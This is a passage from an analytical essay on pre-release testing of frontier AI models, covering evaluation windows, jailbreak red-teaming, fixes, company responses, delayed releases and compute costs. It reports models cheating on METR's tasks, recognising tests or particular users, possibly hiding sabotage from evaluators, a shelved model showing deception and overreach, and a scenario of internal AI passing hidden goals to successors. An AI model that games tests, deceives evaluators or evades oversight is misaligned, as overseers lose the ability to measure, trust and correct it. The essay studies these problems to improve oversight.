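where t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, and the values of a and b are whatever best matches the runs. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the curve passes through one half, which happens when log t = a/b. To locate that point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. When a model passes nearly everything, the point lies beyond the hardest tasks, and a handful of results decide where. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with the set of tasks it was using in mid-2026.

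The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol later that month ran into a different problem. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on the same scaffold, and the estimate depended on how it scored those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
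| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five working years, because METR had no data on several of its most informative long tasks once it excluded the cheating.

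METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Its main conclusion was that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and so could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, not on the test it had set out to run.

More repeats would narrow the confidence intervals but would not make the three estimates agree, since they come from different scoring rules. More time could still have helped, because METR believes that the amount of cheating also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks. It might have reworded the instructions, closed loopholes and run the long tasks again. Charnock and colleagues expect a short time frame to leave little room for this kind of adapting and rerunning.

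Even a clean result has a wide margin of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the time horizons to account for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. If METR's human times were all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 11.3 hours could be anything from 5 to 26 hours.

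### From test results to harm in use

The trend is more robust than the individual measurements. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. A forecaster can extend the trend to the next model without access to that model, so this kind of prediction hardly depends on the length of the window. But a forecaster can't tell from the trend that a model will depart from it, and such models are a large part of the reason for testing before release.

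Equal steps along the trend also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

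The larger difficulty is predicting consequences from performance on test tasks. The number of harmful events in a year is roughly the number of times people use the model, multiplied by the rate of the dangerous behaviour in real use, multiplied by the share of cases in which it does damage. A test before release can estimate at most the rate of the behaviour, and only under the test's conditions. METR's tasks are well specified and mostly scored by software, and it has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has reported that its own models also do less well on real jobs from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set. A tester who ignored this gap would overestimate the risk from a model's ability to do research, but could overestimate or underestimate the risk from harmful behaviour, since messy real situations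 may also provoke conduct that tidy tests do not.

Outside evaluators can remain uncertain even when they have plenty of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on a large amount of confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

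### When more time would not help

A sceptic could argue from this against longer windows. Another week of the same tests will give the same results if the model already passes every task in the set, or if it recognises tests and behaves well in them.

The sceptic is right about reruns of saturated tests, meaning tests that models have nearly maxed out. An extra week is also too short for testers to build harder tasks. METR times most of its tasks by paying skilled people to attempt them. A task that takes a person 160 hours takes at least 20 eight-hour days to time once, which is the whole window that the EU's code of practice recommends. Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks in November, along with more open-ended ones, so saturation can be fixed, but testers have to do that work before the model arrives. Tasks that call for judgement are harder still because software cannot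 score them, and Matt Putz, a contributor to the post, expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

How much recognition weakens testing depends on how often it happens. Suppose a model recognises nine test runs in ten and behaves perfectly in all of those. Then only 300 of 3,000 runs can reveal a 1-in-1,000 behaviour, and the chance of catching it drops from 95% to 26%. A tester could restore the 95% chance by running tests for 100 days instead of 10, so time can in principle make up for partial recognition. If the model recognises every test, no number of runs is enough, and the limit given by the rule of three applies only to tests, not to real use. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research had raised a related worry about the low rates of deception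 it saw in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model's answers may also depend on who is asking. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues examined this in *User Awareness in Frontier Models*, which Transluce's *Research* page dates to 6 August 2026. They ran Claude models in Anthropic's coding tool under 280 user identities, from ordinary Americans to famous AI researchers, each with an email address and a short note on the person's background. The questions were unrelated to the user. With well-known people in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and it graded answers slightly more harshly.

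The average shifts are small, but some individuals produced much larger ones. With Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, as the user, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. Safety researchers, who run many of the evaluations, made up only 23 of the 280 identities but had the five largest overall effects. The pattern extends beyond Claude, since 22 of 24 models from six families reported lower confidence with Askell than with ordinary users, and the difference was statistically significant for 16 of them.

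Reading Claude's reasoning would not have revealed much, because it mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of the main experiment's 14,066 trials. Zhong and colleagues did not find the behaviour obviously harmful, but they are concerned that safety tests, which usually feature invented people and companies, would miss any behaviour that appears only with real ones. A tester could use invented names for a year without noticing it. Once testers know about the effect, they only need more runs with different names to check for it.

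A limit that is harder to get around is that models may hide misbehaviour from evaluators. In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and watched for sabotage of safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell such a simulation from real use. UK AISI found no sabotage in three Anthropic models, but warned that a sophisticated model might act only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. METR made a similar point about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If later models misbehave much less, METR will have to ask whether they have improved or have learned to avoid detection. It thinks an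 ordinary evaluation before release cannot answer that without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

The sceptic is thus right about some of the cases and wrong about others:

| Case | Mainly a failure of | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's search for break-ins | Time | A slower search with a check for missing transcripts |
| Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 | Time and method | Enough time to develop the experiments it wanted |
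| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Method, made worse by lack of time | Reworded tasks, closed loopholes and reruns |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5 | Method | More hard tasks, built in advance |
| Safety tests with invented users | Method | Real identities among the test users |
| UK AISI on sabotage | Method | A way to make a cautious model believe it would succeed |

Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6 formally because it lacked a method, but it seems to have thought it could develop one with more time. A few more days would probably have made no difference, but a couple of months might have.

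METR could work on the trouble it had with Mythos 5 while it waits for the next model, because building and timing hard tasks does not require the new model. Elicitation has to wait for the model itself, since nobody can learn how to get the best out of a model without using it. An evaluator therefore needs months between models to prepare tasks, as well as weeks with each model to learn how to elicit its abilities.

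## From a finding to a fix, and what a later release buys

Weidinger and colleagues argued that a short transition makes it harder for outsiders to mitigate risks as well as anticipate them. A tester can measure a dangerous behaviour well without reducing it, because somebody else has to do most of the work of removing it. METR, for example, could not have retrained GPT-5, however bad the test results had been.

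### The steps after a finding

A finding usually has to pass through five steps before it makes a model safer:

1. Report. The tester tells the developer what happened, with the prompt, the model version and the output. Anyone can do this, if they know where to send it.
2. Reproduction. The developer repeats the failure on its own system. Other outsiders can try too, but only the developer can check a newer version that nobody else has.
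3. Decision. The developer chooses whether to fix the problem, restrict the product, delay it or accept the risk. A government can press for a different choice.
4. Change. Somebody alters the model, a safeguard around it, or the software and institutions it could harm.
5. Retest. The original tester or another one repeats the attack, tries variants, and looks for new failures that the change has caused.

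Outsiders can find a flaw on their own, but they can check the fix only if they still have access after the developer makes it. If their access ends when their report is due, the developer is left to check its own fix. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that the company document what it did and why, and that the outside verifier then retest in the setting where people use the tool. A body overseeing the verifier would receive the full findings, and a business that uses the model would receive the part relevant to its own system.

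A fix may introduce new failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how the model handles biology questions before any outside filter acts. OpenAI had added training data to correct cases where earlier models answered dangerous questions or refused harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 98.9% of the harmless questions, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But its share of safe responses to the most severe questions fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, a decline that a tester who checked only for needless refusals would have missed.

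The same model's release is an unusually detailed example of the whole sequence. Four private red-teaming organisations had access from 3 June 2026, 36 days before general release on 9 July. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which are wordings that get many different forbidden requests past the safeguards. OpenAI revised its safeguards as reports came in, and says it mitigated all of these testers' findings before launch.

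OpenAI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own trick, OpenAI reasons, the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the number of exchanges. Suppose a trick works nine times in ten and the attack takes 50 exchanges. If a single block ends the attempt, the attacker's chance of finishing is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If the attacker can reword the blocked request and carry on, the attack takes only about 56 requests instead of 50. The reasoning therefore depends on blocks having consequences, such as a suspended account.

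OpenAI also measured one repair from start to finish. Its automated red-teaming found a jailbreak that barely reduced the model's ability. When blocking was switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the hacking tasks in the CyberGym benchmark with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards of the time switched on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and after further changes it succeeded on none.

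That zero applies to one attack. The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards over several rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and then testing again. It found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round, often within hours. By launch OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, but the institute expected more red teaming to turn up similar ones. A developer can therefore fix every jailbreak the testers found and still have a system that a skilled team would break again the same day. The time it takes to find a new attack is probably a better measure of progress than the number of old attacks that no longer work.

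### Who can make which fix

| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Retrain the model | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone, but only in their own copy |
| Add filters that watch the model as it writes | Whoever runs the model, usually the developer |
| Limit or ban accounts | The developer, with help from companies that build on its API |
| Restrict what an agent may do without asking | The deployer, meaning the company that puts the model into a product, and the developer |
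| Repair software that the model could attack | The software's owners and security teams |
| Restrict a launch or force a withdrawal | Governments |

Some filters need access that no ordinary customer has. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI introduced classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If the pattern suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it. These patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each one. Outsiders could suggest or attack such a filter, but they could not install it themselves.

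Deployers have more limited tools. A company that builds on OpenAI's models can specify which actions an agent must confirm with the user first. It can also attach an identifier to each of its own users, which lets OpenAI ban one abuser without cutting off the whole product. Both measures reduce the damage within that product, but the model remains just as capable of harm.

Unlike the other fixes, patching works whichever model the attacker uses. A hospital that repairs its network is safer from attacks by GPT-5.6, Anthropic's models and human criminals. Patching also takes the longest to spread, because thousands of organisations have to do it separately. Advance notice gives them more time to patch, which helps people who will never test a model.

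Governments can act on a model after its launch as well as before. In June 2026 Anthropic revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a directive from the US Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This is a crude remedy, because a directive can take a model off the market but only the developer can make the model safer to release again.

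The 2021 paper's view that responsibility falls largely on developers holds up well here, at least for models that stay on a company's own machines. The paper's premises about skill and computing power explain only part of this, because even an outsider with a large computing cluster and excellent engineers could not alter a model that OpenAI hosts.

### What the public record shows about company responses

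Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to find out how often outside evaluators' findings lead to action. Their study, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, appeared on 18 November 2026 and covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

They first extracted every distinct finding about a frontier model. They then kept the adverse ones, meaning empirical results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a credible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own public safety frameworks. This was a sensible choice of standard, because a company can't easily object that it never considered such a result important. Finally, they searched for a company response to each finding that met preset criteria for significant risk.

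| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 |
| Of those 179, with a specific documented company response | 25 (14%) |
| Of those 179, without one | 154 (86%) |
| Of the 211 adverse findings, with documented policy uptake | 40 (19%) |
| Cases of policy uptake that involved binding action | 1 |

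The 86% may include findings that companies acted on. A mitigation counted as a response only if it was specific and proportionate, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and if the company documented it publicly and attributed it explicitly to the finding. A company that failed this test might have repaired a jailbreak quietly so as not to help attackers, retired the model, or included the repair in the next model without crediting anybody. OpenAI's sentence about mitigating all the private testers' findings on GPT-5.6 doesn't specify the findings or the changes, so it would be hard to match to any particular result.

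The true response rate could therefore be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%. If companies had silently fixed half of the 154 findings, the rate would be 57%. The sample also leaves out findings that testers never published. Including them could raise or lower the rate, because testers may not publish problems that the developer fixed promptly or problems that they need the developer's permission to reveal.

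Still, companies' silence is some evidence that they did not act. A company gains goodwill by announcing that it fixed a flaw that a critic found, and system cards already give it a place to do so. It seems unlikely that companies acted on nearly all 154 findings and credited none of them. Casper and his co-authors conclude, more cautiously, that there is limited public evidence of companies consistently responding in a way that others can attribute and verify. For an outsider deciding whether to trust a released model, an undisclosed fix is nearly as bad as no fix, because outsiders cannot retest it.

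Policymakers did little better. They took up about a fifth of the adverse findings, but almost always without imposing any requirements. The Belfer Center study contrasts this with oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It recommends formal mechanisms for response and follow-up in AI, so that developers would no longer decide alone whether to act on a finding.

### When tests changed a release

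Two cases from 2026 had much larger effects than a patched safeguard, and the pressure came from different directions.

In June the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. Axios describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials had been able to preview the model's abilities, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, but nobody named a specific test it had failed.

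OpenAI complied. The government approved access customer by customer during the preview, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Next Web (2026) on 26 June. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* to making this the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders, among others. The preview lasted about two weeks, until OpenAI opened the model to everyone on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

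An outside judgement changed who could use the model and when. It is less clear whether this made the model safer. OpenAI kept testing during the preview and used it partly to find out how often the safeguards blocked legitimate work. But much of this work would have happened anyway, because the private red-teaming had begun three weeks before the preview and OpenAI had not planned to stop looking for jailbreaks at launch.

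In the other case, the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing (cited in CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

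This is evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of its own tests, and it is better evidence than a policy document. In July, by contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after both its own tests and outside ones had found unwanted behaviour. OpenAI had found that the model went beyond users' intentions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. METR had reported an unusually high rate of cheating, and the UK institute had seen the model try to cheat in 12% of samples in its hacking tests, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI suggested that the cheating METR saw might reflect better instruction-following and training for persistence.

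The two decisions may well be consistent, but an outsider cannot tell what standard OpenAI applied on either date. GPT-6.1 Astra could have been much worse, or OpenAI may have become stricter over the summer, when its models broke into another company's systems during testing. The UK institute and METR supplied evidence for the first decision, but OpenAI alone decided what that evidence meant.

### Reporting flaws after release

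Most people who find a flaw have no arrangement with the developer. They are users, academics or security researchers who notice it after launch. By then the access window no longer matters, and the hard part is getting a report to someone who can act on it.

*FLARE-AI*, published in June 2026, surveyed twelve systems for reporting flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Longpre, Zhu and their co-authors also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or could not tell which one covered their problem. Some posted jailbreaks on social media instead.

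Forms for reporting flaws vary widely in length. One of OpenAI's has seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues security threats, has 53. A short form attracts more reports, but they may lack details the developer needs to reproduce the flaw. Claude, for example, comes in many versions and is available through Anthropic's website, its API and other companies' products, and a flaw may appear in only one version or through only one of these routes. Yet most forms have a field only for the model's name, with at most a free-text box for the other details.

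Only three of the twelve systems let people report anonymously. Eight coordinate with other organisations, but recipients do not normally pass reports on. This matters most for flaws that affect many companies' models, because the person who finds one has to fill in a separate form for each developer. Only one system gives guidance on sexual images of children, where a well-meaning reporter could break the law by keeping the evidence.

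The tool that came out of this work, also called FLARE-AI, starts with a few questions and selects the rest based on the answers. It has 17 to 30 fields, six of them required. A reporter can send one standard, machine-readable report to several developers and databases, or download it and handle the rest alone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the tool.

A shared form makes flaws easier to report and reproduce, but it can't make a developer fix them. It could help indirectly. If several organisations hold the same standard record of a flaw, a company can cite that record when it announces a repair, which would make it easier for researchers doing a study like Casper's to connect the repair to the flaw.

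### What outsiders did with GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known attempt to gain time by releasing a language model slowly. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others. It published a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. In the meantime, OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few research partners.

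During that time, researchers at one of those partners, Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of text from GPT-2 models of different sizes. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million one. The small difference between the two largest models made OpenAI more inclined to release the full one. A group at another partner, the Middlebury Institute, fine-tuned GPT-2 on four extremist ideologies and showed that it could produce propaganda for each.

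A team from Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab used only what was already public to build GLTR, a tool that colours each word of a text by how predictable it is to a language model. In their experiment, GLTR raised people's success at spotting generated text from 54% to 72%. This kind of defensive work needed a model from the same family but not the most dangerous one, which is a point in favour of releasing models in stages.

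On 22 August, 75 days before OpenAI released its 1.5-billion-parameter model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version. They estimated that training it would cost about $50,000 in cloud computing. From then on, OpenAI's delay could not keep a model of this size from anyone determined to misuse one.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This is equally consistent with the delay having worked and with the danger having been exaggerated, and there was no ordinary launch of the same model to compare. The nine-month delay did produce research, including one result that influenced the release decision. Today, a rival company could afford to replicate a leading model, but two graduates could not.

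### Whether delay helps

The argument for delaying a release is strongest when a specific group has specific work to do before launch. Security teams can patch software that the new model would otherwise help to attack. Outside testers can finish their experiments and return to check the fixes. The developer can change the model before any business relies on it, and if the parameters will be open, the period before launch is its last chance to do so.

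But wide release has a benefit that no test period fully replaces. A flaw that appears once in a million runs would almost certainly escape testers, but it might appear every day in a widely used product. Users also bring languages, jobs and combinations of software that no tester thought of. *FLARE-AI* argues for outside reports on the grounds that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves when people use a system in unforeseen ways. However, some of these flaws come to light by harming users, and somebody still has to notice and report what went wrong.

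Developers can now get part of this benefit in advance. OpenAI took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, removed the final answer from each and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, which software then labelled. The method predicted, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break the company's harassment policy. When OpenAI tested the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the estimates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the rates in real use.

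The simulation covers only text conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data, and it replaces one answer instead of replaying the whole exchange. It therefore misses attackers who adapt to the new model and uses that only the new model makes possible. Outsiders cannot run it without users' conversations. Still, it weakens the claim that a developer must release a model to learn how ordinary people will fare with it.

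*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, raises a more fundamental objection. Delaying a launch while development continues widens the gap between the models a company uses internally and the ones it offers to the public.

The essay starts from a scenario in which a company first uses a new AI internally to help build a more capable successor, and may repeat this several times before the public sees anything. If one of these internal systems does most of the research and has goals its makers did not intend, it can pass those goals on to its successors. A safety check at the public launch would then come too late, because the model being checked may be able to hide its goals or outmanoeuvre the people trying to stop it. Meanwhile, the public, most researchers and much of government would have an outdated idea of what AI can do, and a few people would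 hold its power.

According to the essay, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, 42 days before it published the system card for Mythos Preview. The essay tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, since the model posed little risk of a global catastrophe. That seems too quick, because harm well short of a global catastrophe can still justify delaying release for some weeks of patching.

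The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term and that its effect over one to five years is unclear, but holds that in the long term delay is likely, though not certain, to be harmful. Perhaps the largest drawback of public release is that rival companies can use the new model in their own research or train their models on its answers, which speeds up the whole field. The essay's author still expects public release to be better on balance, but calls the recommendation tentative.

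The value of delaying a release depends largely on how much of the AI research inside companies is done by AI. If AI does nearly all of it, the main concern is the system used internally, which outside testers don't examine if they wait for the launch. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate such research. For models like that, the ordinary reasons for a delay still largely apply, and criminal misuse of a chatbot is a more immediate concern than a successor model inheriting its predecessor's goals.

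Without a full release, outsiders could still learn what the developer measured from a published system card, and selected researchers could check some of it. The essay's guess is that limited access loses most of the benefits of a public launch. GPT-2 is some evidence against this, since a few partners and a smaller public version were enough for some useful work. But GPT-2 was a much simpler model, and nobody was using it to build its successor.

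The essay advises delaying a public launch only when the company also slows development and internal use. Anthropic has since tried something close to this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Smaller experiments continue. Such a delay holds back the internal model too, so it does not widen the gap.

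The six-week pause may not delay the technology much either. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of its length. So short a delay is plausible if research continues during the pause and makes the eventual training run more productive.

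The estimate does not show whether the pause was worthwhile. Anthropic's security and alignment staff get the full six weeks before the next training run, even if the pause delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. Outside testers gain much less, mainly time to build harder tasks.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, which widens the gap between the public and the company's staff. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on capabilities, which narrows the gap. If outside testers had the model during those two weeks, they could report a problem before Anthropic used the model to help build its successor.

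## The computing power needed to test and adapt models

Outside testers who have enough time can still run out of computing power. Training a model and adapting one take very different amounts of computing power, though Weidinger and colleagues assumed that both take a great deal. Most outsiders only run a model to test it. Training, adapting and running a model each have a compute threshold, the least computing power an outsider needs for the task.

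### Training and fine-tuning

Engineers estimate the arithmetic needed to train a model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it processes, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about four more, because it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. Running a finished model takes only the first two.

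Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, roughly the scale of Meta's Llama 3 70B, takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or 150,000 times fewer.

The table below converts these figures into dollars, on the assumption that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 40% of its peak) and costs $2.50 an hour. The hourly rate comes from *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face. The last row is based on the 5.4 billion tokens that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could have used in one full-length attempt at each of METR's 170 tasks.

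| Task, for a 70-billion-parameter model | Tokens | Operations | Hours on one chip | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million | $11 million |
| Fine-tune | 100 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | $73 |
| Run a large agent evaluation | 5.4 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁰ | 525 | $1,300 |

The training figure covers one successful run and excludes failed experiments, data and staff. The premise is clearly right about training but looks wrong about fine-tuning, at least by this count of operations.

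The evaluation takes 18 times as many operations as the fine-tuning. METR saw little benefit beyond 5 million tokens per attempt, but even with that limit the evaluation takes nearly three times as many operations. These ratios are the same for models of any size. They probably understate the difference in cost, because chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time. In 2021 a typical test consisted of short questions and answers, so Weidinger and colleagues had little reason to list testing among the expensive tasks.

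Some laws also use the number of training operations to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies above 10²⁶. These thresholds are a poor guide to what an outsider can afford. Few universities could train the example model, even though it falls below both thresholds. Yet anyone with a few dollars can ask a hundred questions of a public model that exceeds both.

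### Why a cheap fine-tuning run can still need a cluster

One chip could do the arithmetic for the fine-tuning run in 29 hours, but the job doesn't fit on one chip. Ordinary fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. The parameter itself takes two bytes and its gradient (how much and in which direction to change it) takes another two. The remaining 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that keep the training stable. For 70 billion parameters, that makes

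70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes.

An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the job needs at least 14 chips, which in practice means two servers of eight chips each, joined by a fast connection. A university group might easily afford $73 of chip time but have no way to get 16 connected chips at once.

Low-rank fine-tuning, usually called LoRA, removes most of this obstacle. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published it in June 2021, about six months before Weidinger and colleagues' paper appeared. It freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. If W is one of the model's large tables of parameters, the adapted model uses

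W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 67 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the two together have 262,144 numbers, which is 256 times fewer. Only these numbers need gradients, precise copies and running averages.

The frozen model must still fit in memory, where it takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Engineers can compress it to half a byte per parameter, or 35 gigabytes, which fits on one chip with room for the other data that training needs. LoRA cuts the arithmetic by about a third at most, much less than it cuts memory, because every token must still pass through the whole model in both directions.

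So an outsider with one good chip can adapt a 70-billion-parameter model, provided the developer has published the parameters. For a closed model, the outsider depends on the developer's fine-tuning service, if there is one. OpenAI offers none for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), an entry in a software directory. Larger open-weight models are harder to fit in memory. Many use only a small part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed. One with a trillion parameters still takes 500 gigabytes after compression, which requires seven chips.

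A tester can also conclude less from a failed attack that used LoRA. Even if the tester cannot remove a model's safeguards by training a small correction on one chip, an attacker with a cluster might still remove them by retraining every parameter.

Outsiders who only want to run an open-weight model can avoid the memory problem by renting it from a hosting company, but they are then less certain what they tested. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that some providers replace the model behind a connection without notice. Services that pass requests on to several hosts can also deliver differently compressed versions under one name.

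### The price of one evaluation

Most outside testers pay by the token, so their bill is roughly

cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

Developers charge different prices for the text a model reads (input) and the text it writes (output). Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. TrustList gives the same list prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At these prices, a test with 1,000 questions, each with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output, costs $24 ($4 for input and $20 for output), which almost anyone can afford.

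Testing agents can be expensive. An evaluation like METR's has 170 tasks and six runs of each, or 1,020 runs. If each run uses 4.9 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens, it costs $39.20 + $4 = $43.20 at list price, and the whole evaluation costs about $44,000.

Most of that input is text the model has already read, because an agent works in steps and the software sends it the whole record so far at each step. Developers charge less for this repeated text when it is cached, meaning stored for reuse. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList lists $0.40 per million tokens for cached text and $10 per million for adding new text to the cache. If 4.5 million of the 4.9 million input tokens are repeats, a run costs $1.80 + $4 + $4 = $9.80, and the evaluation costs about $10,000. Test software that handles caching badly can quadruple the bill.

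The testing company Artificial Analysis spent $26.54 per task when it ran Fable 5.2 through its index, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). At that rate, 1,020 runs would cost about $27,000, which falls between these two estimates. The index has different tasks, so this is only a rough check.

Longer tasks raise the bill faster than their length suggests. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record. Over n steps the agent reads

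2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1) tokens.

The agent reads 10.1 million tokens in a run of 100 steps and 40.2 million, about four times as many, in a run of 200. OpenAI doubles the input price for any request above 272,000 tokens, and this agent's requests exceed that length after step 136. Going from 100 to 200 steps therefore raises the input cost of one run from $81 to $494 without caching, and from about $6 to $30 with it.

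Testers can get 30% off OpenAI's prices if they let it take up to two hours to answer each request. But an agent needs each answer before it can take the next step, so a run of 100 steps could take up to 200 hours, or more than eight days. A tester with ten business days can hardly use this discount for long tasks.

### How many tokens an agent needs

Testers can save computing power by stopping each run after a fixed number of tokens, but they may then underestimate the model. *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, measured this effect by letting models run far past the usual limits. About 8% of the institute's narrow hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. No model completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than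 30 million tokens.

For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt lengthened the estimated time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. This horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, a stricter measure than METR's 50%. At about $2 per million tokens, the average in the cached example above, one attempt costs $5 with the lower limit and $100 with the higher one. A set of 78 tasks would cost $390 or $7,800, and a tester who could afford only the lower limit would report that the model is much less dangerous.

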